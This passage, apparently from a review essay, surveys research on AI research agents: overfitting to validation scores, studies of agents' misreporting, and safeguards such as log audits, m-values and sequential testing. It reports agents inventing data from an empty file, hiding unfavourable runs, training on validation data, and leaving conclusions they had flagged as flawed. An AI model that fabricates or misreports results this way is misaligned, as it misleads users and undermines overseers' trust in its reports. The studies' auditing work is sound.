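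They therefore attribute this to unreliable scoring. When each model is scored on its own random split of the data, some models get an easy split, and the search keeps them. On a common split, luck affects all the models equally, so it cancels out when they are compared, as it did for the correlated methods above. Programming errors are worse. In some runs, a faulty scoring script gave a perfect validation score, which no correctly scored model could beat, and the search made no further progress.

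The separate program changed several things at once, including the splits, who computed the scores and whether the agent could see the labels. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, except that the final untouched part had a small effect.

Validation scores can be poor guides even without these faults. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), they correctly predicted which solution would do better on the test set only 72.2% of the time. Quick scores can be even less informative. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared five ways of generating candidate changes to an image classifier. The researchers scored the candidates after one pass through the training data and then retrained them for 20 passes. In one setting, the correlation between the quick score and the later result was −0.02, and the broadest search found the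 highest quick scores but had the worst results after retraining. A score with no information makes the final choice random, so the broadest search may have come last by bad luck, but its high quick scores were not a sign of progress.

### Long searches that barely overfit

Adaptive search does not always produce much false progress. Bertran, Roth and Wu had Claude Opus build models for eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. The agent tried up to several hundred versions per dataset and saw a numerical validation score for each one. These scores stayed close to the models' scores on a second holdout set that the agent never saw.

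The agent did just as well when it learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On the five classification tasks, the two scores then differed by between 0 and 1.9 points. The useful changes were evidently large enough to show up without precise scores. They were also simple to describe. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent came within 5% of the first agent's performance after reading a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A strategy that fits into so few words can't contain much information about individual validation cases.

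Human competitions show a similar pattern. Bertran, Roth and Wu cite an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little substantial overfitting, although entrants could check their public scores throughout. They also cite a 2025 study of automated tuning, which found that overfitting was common and usually mild but occasionally made a model perform worse than it did with its default settings.

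These results are compatible with the losses on MLE-bench. Bertran, Roth and Wu used a neutral prompt and validation sets of 5,000 cases or more, and a program outside the agent scored every model on the same cases. When they instead told agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation data itself, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation cases.

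### Larger holdouts and a separate final choice

The argument for larger holdouts is mainly mathematical. The bias of the best score and the margin in the theorem both shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so using ten times as many cases cuts both to about a third. The largest validation set in the eight-dataset experiment had 50,000 cases. If 20 independent methods each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best score on a set of that size would be only 0.3 percentage points too high.

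Choosing the final model on separate data can also help. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to rewrite scheduling-style puzzles so that a computer could solve them faster. Each search returned either the fastest version on the training puzzles or the best candidate on a second set. Choosing on the second set gave larger speed-ups on new puzzles for all ten search strategies. In the Kaggle experiment, a separate final set made little difference, perhaps because the scores that guided the search were already reliable.

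A second set of data improves the choice, but the winner's score on it is still the best of several, so it is slightly too high. To get an unbiased score, the agent needs a third set that it uses only once, after choosing. In a small dataset, that third set may be too small to give a precise estimate. For example, if an agent held back a tenth of the 420 school districts for a final check and controlled for English learners, the 95% interval for the class-size effect in those 42 districts would run from roughly −3.5 to +1.3 points, which is too wide to distinguish a real effect from chance.

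## How often do agents' reports claim more than their analyses found?

After finishing an analysis, an agent summarizes its files, logs and failed attempts in a few pages of prose. Most readers see only those pages, so a report that doesn't match the work behind it can mislead them even if the analysis was sound.

### Four failures of reporting

A report can make a claim stronger than the result behind it. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe an agent that compared two ways of forecasting the energy a building needs for heating and cooling. Its abstract opened with the finding that a simple model's error was 22.4% lower than a neural network's. The arithmetic was correct, but the network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variance, while the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. In its own review of the work, the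 agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the abstract unchanged. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the simple model explained about

1 − (1 − 0.076) × 0.776² ≈ 0.44, or 44%,

of the variance, so a working network would probably have beaten it.

Agents can also leave unfavourable results out of their reports. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents in Epoch AI's experiment repeated nearly identical training runs, submitted the luckiest one, and disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all.

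Agents' reports sometimes present a number from one experiment as the result of another. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a paper that reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but in the agent's files that figure came from the baseline the method was supposed to improve on. Another paper gave 0.045 as an error, but the number was a standard deviation from a different run.

Finally, an agent can report a result it never obtained. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a file for machine sensor readings that contained nine column headings and no data. The agent reported loading 2,400 rows. It then gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named machines that did not appear in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

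The rates below measure unreliable reporting, which is broader than false optimism. Overclaiming and omission usually make a conclusion too optimistic, but misplaced or invented numbers can also make a method look worse than it is, as when a number comes from the wrong run.

### Problems that agents noticed and left in place

Fei and colleagues collected 800 runs to find out where automated research goes wrong. They prepared 100 tasks from published work in seven scientific fields. Each task told the agent what earlier studies had established and what remained puzzling, but not how to proceed. Each of eight language models attempted every task once, from the first idea to a final report and a review of that report. The tasks were not designed to trick the agents, but 70 of them had no external measure of success, so the agent had to judge its own progress.

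A separate AI judge then checked each run's logs, code, data and report against a list of 45 failure patterns. It found "overclaiming with concealed negative results" in 78.1% of runs. In 82.5%, it found that the agent had identified a serious problem in its own work but reported the conclusion anyway, as in the energy example.

The 78.1% figure combines two failures, overstating a result and hiding an unfavourable one, so it doesn't show how often each occurs. It is also a weak measure of severity, because projects average 92 steps and a single instance anywhere in one could be enough for it to count.

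To check the judge, three experts labelled 50 of the runs. Cohen's kappa between their labels and the judge's was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts confirmed 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge detected 81% of those the experts found. Fei and colleagues report these figures only for all 45 patterns combined, so the error in the two headline rates is unknown. They also place the pattern behind the 82.5% in a group whose labels they consider less reliable.

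The judge recorded 12,712 failures, or about 16 of the 45 patterns per run. An automatic checker sent back any analysis that lacked coverage or depth, which may have led the judge to report problems at every stage.

Invented results were much rarer than inadequately supported claims, and their frequency varied widely by model. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Inadequately supported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. Stronger models therefore seem less likely to invent results, but not much less likely to overstate real ones.

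### Descriptions that do not match the work

Mismatches between a paper and its files were also common in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark built with scientists at US national laboratories. The scientists contributed 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up research, and each of nine agents wrote a paper on every idea. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 papers (84%) on integrity, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

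The rate is so high partly because a paper had to meet every integrity criterion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the judgments and counted 2,376 criteria, about 18 per paper, of which the papers failed 20%. Under an all-or-nothing rule, even a paper with only a 1% chance of failing each criterion would fail overall with probability

1 − 0.99^18 ≈ 0.17, or 17%,

if the criteria were independent. Small discrepancies counted too. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeats where the agent had run nine.

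The failures were concentrated in a few areas. The described method did not match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, and numbers could not be traced to a source in 38%. Only 5% of the checks for selective reporting failed. That is hard to reconcile with the 78.1% above, unless most of that figure is overstatement or the two judges applied very different standards for what an agent must disclose. Omission is probably the least well measured of the four failures.

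To find out where unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. After they removed settings and other figures that were not results, 211 remained. The agents' files supported 158 of these. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source. The sample was chosen to include many numbers that were easy to trace. After a correction for this, roughly a quarter to a third of all reported numbers were unsupported, and about 81% of those came from the wrong source.

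Two people independently labelled 48 of the numbers. Their kappa was 0.75 at first, and 0.89 after one of them changed four labels that broke the written rules. The agent may have calculated some numbers without saving the results, so a number without a source is not necessarily invented.

The verdicts on whole papers were less robust. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 papers, and it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6. Each judge was highly consistent with itself, so repeating the grading with either one would not have revealed how much the pass rate depended on the choice of judge.

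Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, looked for similar mismatches in the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on the scores of published AI models. Its public release contains 188 repositories, each with a report, code and results. Without running any code, they found at least one inconsistency in 28 of the 96 repositories they could check (29%). One report attributed a lower error to one statistical adjustment, but the code performed a different one. Three AI models suggested possible problems, and three of the authors verified them, settling disagreements by discussion.

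The other 92 repositories lacked data, code or some other necessary part. If none of them contained an inconsistency, the rate for the whole collection would be 15%, and if all of them did, it would be 64%. The most common problem was code that departed substantially from the described method (10 cases), followed by test data leaking into training (7). Six of the recorded issues, such as missing software or exposed passwords, make a repository harder to use but do not make its claims false.

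A report can be misleading even when its numbers are reproducible. Shen and colleagues reproduced the reported scores of 33 repositories, but 8 of those repositories still had an inconsistency between the description and the code. Someone who only reran the code to check the score might have missed it.

### Invented data when honest completion is impossible

Unlike the earlier tasks, those in *SciIntegrity-Bench* were designed to provoke misconduct. Yang and colleagues wrote 33 scenarios that an agent could not honestly complete, for example because a data file was empty or a required online service was unavailable. The instructions discouraged giving up. Seven models each attempted every scenario, for 231 runs in total.

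The published rate of 34.2% can be misread because Yang and colleagues describe it in places as fabrication or misrepresentation. It combines 36 runs with explicit misconduct (15.6%) and 43 runs they labelled "flawed", which they define as poor work without misconduct. They assigned the labels themselves, using checklists they had written in advance, and did not measure how well they agreed with one another.

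The overall rate also depends on the mix of traps. 95% of runs were flawed or worse when a scenario set a constraint the agent could not meet, and 81% were when data were missing. No run had a problem in the scenarios that tempted agents to use test data during tuning or to emphasise only favourable measures. The overall rate would have been much higher with more scenarios of the first two kinds and fewer of the last two.

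Comparisons within the experiment are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed explicit misconduct in 1 of its 33 runs, GPT-5.2 in 2 and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. The instructions mattered too. In a follow-up on missing data, Yang and colleagues compared the original instructions with a version that left out the passage forbidding agents to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, with 63 runs of each.

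| | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent generated artificial data | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Agent did so without saying so | 20.6% | 3.2% |

Agents made up data about equally often in both versions, but without the pressure they nearly always admitted it. Openly artificial data can be useful for demonstrating a method, but conclusions about a real machine need real readings. The results also contradict the paper's claim that every model generated artificial data in all the missing-data scenarios, since more than two-fifths of runs in the follow-up did not.

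### What human reviewers found in FARS papers

In its first public run, Analemma's automated research system FARS produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026, *FARS*) recruited volunteers to review them, with access to the code, logs and raw output behind each paper. The volunteers, who included two of the system's developers, wrote 282 reviews covering 140 papers. They chose which papers to review, and FARS found its own research topics, so neither the papers nor the tasks were selected to expose misconduct.

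Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 47 reviews (16.7%), affecting 39 papers (27.9%). Both figures are far below the 84% from *Into the Unknown*, but human reviewers with limited time may well have missed discrepancies that an AI judge would catch by checking every file.

Reviewers of the same paper hardly agreed about integrity. Of the 140 papers, 45 had one review, 48 had two and 47 had three. If reviewers had raised the 47 flags at random, the expected number of papers with at least one would have been

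45 × 0.167 + 48 × 0.306 + 47 × 0.421 ≈ 42,

which is close to the actual 39. With real agreement, the flags would have fallen on fewer papers. The paper-level rate therefore depends on how many people looked, and would probably have been higher with three reviews for every paper.

Tang and colleagues also had a language model classify the text of the reviews. It classified 44% of them as describing at least one kind of integrity failure, including many that the reviewer had treated as an ordinary weakness. Fabricated results came up in 7% of reviews, and faults in experimental design, which include unfair comparisons and suppressed unfavourable runs, came up in 23%.

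### An ordinary clinical analysis

The evidence so far comes mostly from agents that write whole research papers. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a more everyday task in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated at a London hospital for a disease that damages central vision, and asked it for standard analyses of how patients' sight changed over time. A published study of the same records provided reference answers. The agent carried out an analysis in 18 of the 27 runs and finished it in 17 of those.

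The researchers compared each summary of results with the run's log, line by line. The two matched in nearly all runs. In one exception, the agent's program had crashed and the summary gave results from a corrected version without mentioning the crash.

The agent also wrote up each analysis in the style of a journal article. A clinician judged 8 of the 17 write-ups fully satisfactory and found clinically meaningful errors in 2 (12%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1% to 36%. All the runs used the same dataset and model, so the rate is even less certain for other datasets and models.

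Some accurately reported analyses were still wrong. The published hazard ratio was 1.434, meaning that patients reached good vision about 43% faster for every five additional letters they could read on an eye chart. Five runs mistakenly controlled for the number of injections and obtained lower ratios, between 1.22 and 1.33. One run split patients' follow-up into too many intervals, which inflated a measure of the model's predictive accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867. A reader who checked these reports against the logs would find no discrepancy, because the logs contained the same mistakes.

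Some apparent errors were only differences in units. Five runs gave a hazard ratio of 1.075, which looks like a much weaker effect. But it referred to a single letter, and

1.075^5 ≈ 1.436,

almost exactly the published figure. A reader who overlooked the unit would underestimate the effect, although the agent had calculated it correctly.

### Why an average would mean nothing

| Study | What counted as a failure | Rate | Who judged | Agreement | Designed to provoke it? |
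|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Overclaiming with hidden negative results | 78% of 800 runs | AI judge | 0.75 over all patterns, unknown for this one | No |
| *Into the Unknown* | Failing any integrity criterion | 84% of 135 papers | AI judge | A second AI judge passed twice as many in a sample | No |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Number taken from the wrong source | 81% of unsupported numbers | Two people | 0.89 | No |
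| Yang and colleagues | Misconduct or flawed work | 34% of 231 runs | The authors | Not measured | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Any inconsistency with the code | 29% of 96 repositories | Three authors, with AI help | Not given | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Any integrity flag | 28% of 140 papers | Volunteer reviewers | Close to chance | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Any fault in the written account | 53% of 17 runs | One clinician | Not given | No |

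The average of the five rates for larger sets of runs, papers or repositories, about 51%, does not measure how often agents misreport their work, because the studies define misreporting differently. For example, one study can fail a paper for a missing log entry that another would not detect. The 81% is a share only of numbers already known to be unsupported. Weighting the studies by size would not help, because the average would then mostly reflect the largest study's definition, which the others did not use.

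Even a single study can produce several rates. The FARS reviews give 17%, 28% or 44%, depending on whether you count flagged reviews, flagged papers or reviews that describe any failure. *SciIntegrity-Bench* gives 16% or 34%. A reader who wants to know how often an agent will mislead them has to decide which error matters to them and find its rate on the task closest to theirs.

### Agents that withdrew their best claims

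Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest contrary evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original papers' authors graded the results.

Both agents started with ambitious positive claims and abandoned them when experiments failed. In one run, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. In the other, a new experiment briefly seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. In a third run, on one of the same questions,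 GPT-5.6 Sol also honestly reported a negative result.

The choice of model cannot explain the difference. *Into the Unknown* also tested Opus 4.8, and none of the model's 15 papers passed the integrity check. In the 800-run study, overclaiming with hidden negative results was among Opus 4.8's ten most frequent failures.

Supervision is a more plausible explanation. The main agents had instructions to double-check their helper agents' work, and they caught all five cases in which a helper misreported a result. They also sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, whose repeated criticism led them to narrow their claims and add caveats. In the 800-run study, agents reviewed their own reports but were not required to act on what they found.

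The agents also had more time: six days, compared with the five hours or so that Opus 4.8 typically spent on a paper in *Into the Unknown*. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no relationship between running time and integrity after accounting for the agent and the task, so extra time probably helps only if the agent uses it for checking. The task may also have mattered, because the agents had to produce a paper, and once their positive ideas had failed, a negative result was the easiest one to write honestly.

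Part of the contrast comes from the researchers' focus on deception in favour of a marketable result. Negative claims can also go too far. One agent tried a handful of signals inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had raised the same objection in its own final review but left the conclusion in the paper. By the standard of the 800-run study, this would probably count as a problem that the agent noticed but did not correct. The other reviewer, David Africa, thought the results in the paper he reviewed clearly came from choices made after the fact.

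Three runs are too few to establish a low rate. If each run had a 28% chance of a serious integrity problem, as in the FARS audit, all three would be clean 37% of the time. At 78%, this would happen only about 1% of the time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the 800-run study. Applying the same AI judge to the published logs would show how much of the difference comes from the definition used.

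### Comparison with human researchers

Human papers also contain many reporting errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 study that used the program statcheck to recalculate about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers from the test statistics printed beside them. About half of the papers contained at least one inconsistency. The lower share of FARS papers with an integrity flag, 28%, does not show that the agents were more accurate, because statcheck finds every mismatch of one kind, including harmless rounding errors, whereas the FARS reviewers had to notice a problem and consider it serious.

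Statcheck also cannot determine whether a consistent p-value came from the experiment that the paper describes, because it reads only the paper. Finding a misattributed number requires the original output files, which human researchers seldom publish in full. Agents leave a detailed record of almost everything they do, so an auditor has a better chance of catching such errors in their reports. A fair comparison, which none of these studies made, would need people and agents to work on the same questions, with complete logs from both and judges who did not know which was which.

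The eye-disease study offers a small direct comparison between agents and a published analysis. The published analysis did not account for patients who contributed more than one eye, and several variables violated an assumption of its statistical model. The agents repeated these flaws without having seen the original code. An evaluation that scores agents by how closely they match published work would count that as success.

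## Which safeguards reduce these failures, and what do they miss?

Auditors found most of these reporting failures by comparing an agent's report with its code, logs and results. Researchers have tested several safeguards, including logs. As described earlier, the Overlap check exposes an agent that finds effects in noise, and the reusable holdout protects a test set from overuse. Neither shows whether a sound-looking analysis was one of many that the agent could have reported.

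### Giving the auditor the logs

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help an auditor detect faults. For each of four suspected faults, they assembled 200 research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the projects from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together. Both times, its instructions named the fault to look for.

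| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults missed with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 13% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 17% | 22% |
| Reporting the best-looking metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24% | 29% |
| Selecting experiments by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 33% | 27% |
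| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 22% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Adding the logs and code improved accuracy most for detecting training on test data, but that part of the experiment was also the most artificial. Neither system had trained on test data by itself, so the researchers planted the fault in the code and edited the logs to match, and a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one. With logs and code, the auditor was worst at detecting selection by test results, the fault closest to p-hacking, and missed a third of the cases.

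False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 contain a fault. The auditor with logs and code would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound papers. The chance that a flagged paper has a fault is then

78 / (78 + 270) ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

This figure could help an editor decide which papers a person should check first, but it is far too low to justify rejecting a paper automatically. With the paper alone, it would be about 10.5%, barely above the 10% for a paper picked at random.

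Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research. They caution that their method may not catch deliberate evasion or faults that leave no trace in the logs. A user could also run an agent ten times and submit only the log of the most favourable run, which would be complete and accurate but would not show the other nine.

### How unusual is the reported result?

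A log shows what one agent tried, but not what other competent analysts would have found. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this, the m-value. It compares a reported result with the results of all acceptable analyses of the same data, meaning those that pass a review for major methodological errors:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

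The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values. Unlike a p-value, which concerns new data under a fixed analysis, an m-value concerns new analyses of the same data.

Suppose there are 200 acceptable analyses of the school data, and a report states that one extra student per teacher lowers scores by 2.2 points. If 4 of the 200 give a drop at least that large, then

m = 2 × 4/200 = 0.04.

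A report of the median drop would have an m-value of about 1. A small m-value means few acceptable analyses would have produced such an extreme result.

Miao and colleagues estimate m-values with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with supportive, opposing and neutral personas each fit about 100 models, and an AI reviewer removes those with major errors. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 models and cost about $100. The same set can be reused for every published estimate on that question.

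The Z statistic ranged from −5.3 to 2.9 across the middle 95% of these models, so an analyst could have reported a significant effect in either direction. The corresponding range of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. Of the human teams' estimates, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the agents' models.

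Of the statistically significant human estimates, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Comparing only significant results is fairer because they tend to be extreme.

Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but human teams may also have used methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human estimates came from methods absent from the agents' models, and in the finance experiments agents used a narrower range of methods than people did. If the agents' range is too narrow, some honest human results will look extreme. Repeating the procedure with Codex gave nearly the same ranking of the human estimates (correlation 0.93), but this can't rule out habits that both agents share.

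The m-value can also miss bias that is large enough to matter. Reports from agents with opposing personas differed by 5.7 in their Z statistics on average. If the two groups lay equally far from the centre of the agents' models, and those models roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be

(2.9 + 5.3) / 3.92 ≈ 2.1.

Each group's average would then lie about 1.4 standard deviations from the centre (2.85/2.1), giving an m-value of about 0.17. Most of the belief-driven reports in the same paper would therefore pass a threshold of 0.05.

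A low m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. An unusual analysis may be the only one that includes an important control variable. And if most analysts make the same mistake, a report with that mistake will have an m-value near 1.

### Can an AI reviewer decide which analyses are acceptable?

The m-value depends on the AI reviewer that removes bad analyses. Miao and colleagues had human experts check 40 of the reports, and the AI reviewer agreed with the majority of experts on 28 of them, or 70%. The experts passed 78% of the sample. If the AI reviewer passed 86% of it, as it did of all the reports, two reviewers making unrelated decisions would agree

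0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70, or 70%,

of the time. Miao and colleagues prefer a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to high pass rates. It gives 0.52, which they call moderate. Even so, this small sample provides little evidence that the AI reviewer rejects the same analyses that experts would.

An AI auditor may also miss the same problems as the agent it checks, as may have happened in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. Using a different company's model can help, and Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review Claude's work. But models from different companies can make the same choices. For example, Claude and GPT agents both fitted trend lines to the finance data.

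### Testing the alternatives to a published analysis

Repeated agent runs mostly produce the same few analysis choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao instead have one agent list the choices and other agents test them. They call this agentic multiverse analysis, after multiverse analysis, which means running many defensible versions of an analysis and reporting all the results.

Five agents divide the work, and none checks its own. One reproduces the published estimate from the authors' data. Another lists alternative ways to define variables, select the sample and build the model. Before seeing any new estimates, a third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and chooses the method for calculating p-values. A fourth writes code to run combinations of the most important options, and a fifth reviews the code.

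The code reviews found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had built a placebo test, which should show no effect, in a way that let in the real effect. The agents resolved or rebutted every finding before reporting results.

Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 analyses in total. The procedure took two to five hours of agent time and cost $28 to $96 per study. The main measure is the survival rate, the share of analyses in which the effect has the published direction and a p-value below 0.05. The table shows five of the studies.

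| Study | Same direction | Survival rate | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Effect about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance depends on how the p-value treats units in the same area |
| E | 22% | 0% | Result comes from comparisons with units already treated |
| H | 77% | 0% | No significant result under a test based on the random assignment |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all surviving analyses show an effect before treatment began |

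The direction of an effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. In study C, whole areas received the treatment together, but the original p-value was calculated at a finer level. Units in one area share much of the same random variation, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent units. Correcting for this raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15 and left the estimate unchanged.

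A low survival rate can mean that the data are too limited to detect a real effect reliably. If a real effect is two standard errors from zero, a sound analysis will give a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time, so the expected survival rate is about 50% even if every alternative is valid. A high survival rate can also be misleading. In study J, 90 of the 91 surviving analyses also showed an "effect" on outcomes from before the treatment.

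The results also depend on which model lists and rates the choices. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the entire procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. For study H, it chose a different defensible way of calculating p-values and got a survival rate of 38% instead of 0%. For another study, it got 46% instead of 10% because it never proposed a control for trends that differed between groups. In every case Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an important choice made the published result look more robust, so they recommend combining lists from several models.

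The procedure's false-alarm rate is not yet known. Measuring it would require testing the procedure on studies whose robustness is already known, including some with planted weaknesses. The ten studies were not a random sample, so their survival rates do not show how much published research is fragile.

### Finding choices that nobody listed

A list of choices drawn up in advance can leave out important ones. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 decisions in one set of football analyses fitted none of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a system that builds the list from the analysts' code instead.

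ForkSCOPE uses a language model to find passages of code that implement analytical decisions and group those that do the same thing. The model then checks whether one competent analyst could use two options in the same script. If not, ForkSCOPE treats them as alternatives at a fork, a point where analysts must choose. It keeps doubtful cases separate by default, because merging different decisions would make analysts appear to agree, and it refers unresolved cases to a person.

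Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the red-card question. It identified 3,946 decisions and grouped them into 317 forks, most of which appeared in only a few analyses. Only 17 forks appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided them substantially.

Of these 17 choices in the analysis, how to calculate standard errors had the most influence on the agents' verdicts on the hypothesis. Together, the choices predicted about 26% of the variation in verdicts among held-out runs, but only 3% of the variation in the estimated effect. Even a careful list of the main choices therefore leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

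ForkSCOPE also shows which decisions are missing from a report. It could recover about 64% of the decisions in agents' code and 53% of those in human code from the written reports alone. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were missing from the reports entirely. The other unrecovered decisions were presumably described too vaguely to reconstruct.

The system hides how each option affects the result, so a reviewer can judge the options without knowing which answer each one supports. But it can map only choices on which existing analyses differ, so if every agent fits a trend line, the system won't show that as a choice.

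### Committing before the next model exists

Preregistration means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data, so that the results cannot influence the plan. It offers little protection when a language model creates the data, for example by labelling texts, because a researcher can privately try many prompts and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to using a model that does not exist yet.

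The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompt, settings, statistical test and rules for deciding which future models qualify. The final analysis must use the first qualifying model released after registration, so the researcher cannot tune the prompt to that model's quirks. A prompt tuned to one model often fails on the next.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written. The researchers assumed none were, because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read pairs of daily food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, so if a model consistently favored the second day, its answers would falsely suggest that people had cut down.

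The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a result as manufactured if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day for at least 53% of the diaries. A combination that manufactured a false result on one model failed to reproduce it on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

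They then preregistered the experiment and waited for the next model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on this one. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

These percentages are easier to interpret alongside how often false results arise anyway. On the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results crossed the 53% threshold, so a combination chosen at random would have failed about 76% of the time. The dishonest researcher therefore gained almost nothing by searching on the old model, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. On the review task, 12% of all results crossed the threshold, but 26% of the manufactured results carried over, so some of the bias seems to have transferred.

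The false-positive rate on the diaries is still high, at about 24%, largely because the 53% threshold is lenient. Choosing days by coin toss would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, and a conventional test at the 5% level would require at least 59. Preregistration removes the advantage of searching, but the researcher still needs a sound test.

Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the protocol would miss real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day was truly lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Measurements with the next model confirmed an effect about as often as repeat measurements with the original model, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped for every effect size. This rules out a large loss of power but not a small one. The main drawback is the wait, a median of about ten days.

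A researcher could register many plans privately and report only the one that works. Public registries would make this harder, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) recommends a central public registry for all AI-generated hypotheses. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced a false result with at least one combination.

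Like rerunning an agent, the protocol cannot expose a chance pattern in data that already exist.

### Testing repeatedly with a fixed error rate

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, offer a way to keep testing without raising the overall false-positive rate. In their system, POPPER, one agent proposes a consequence of the hypothesis to test, and a second agent runs the test and reports a p-value. The system converts each p-value into an e-value:

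e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√p. An e-value works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most one dollar. A gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings then has at most a one in ten chance of reaching ten dollars, no matter when they stop. POPPER multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 10.

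In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use for signalling. The first test gave a p-value of 1, and so an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and e ≈ 5.33, which brought the product to about 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the published total is consistent with counting it as 0.5. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and e ≈ 23.1:

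0.5 × 5.33 × 0.5 × 23.1 ≈ 30.8,

which is above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The two uninformative tests each halved the evidence. An agent using this method cannot ignore its failures.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test must be true too. Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen, so POPPER's design agent sees only column names and descriptions before choosing a test. The decision to stop testing must depend only on the results so far.

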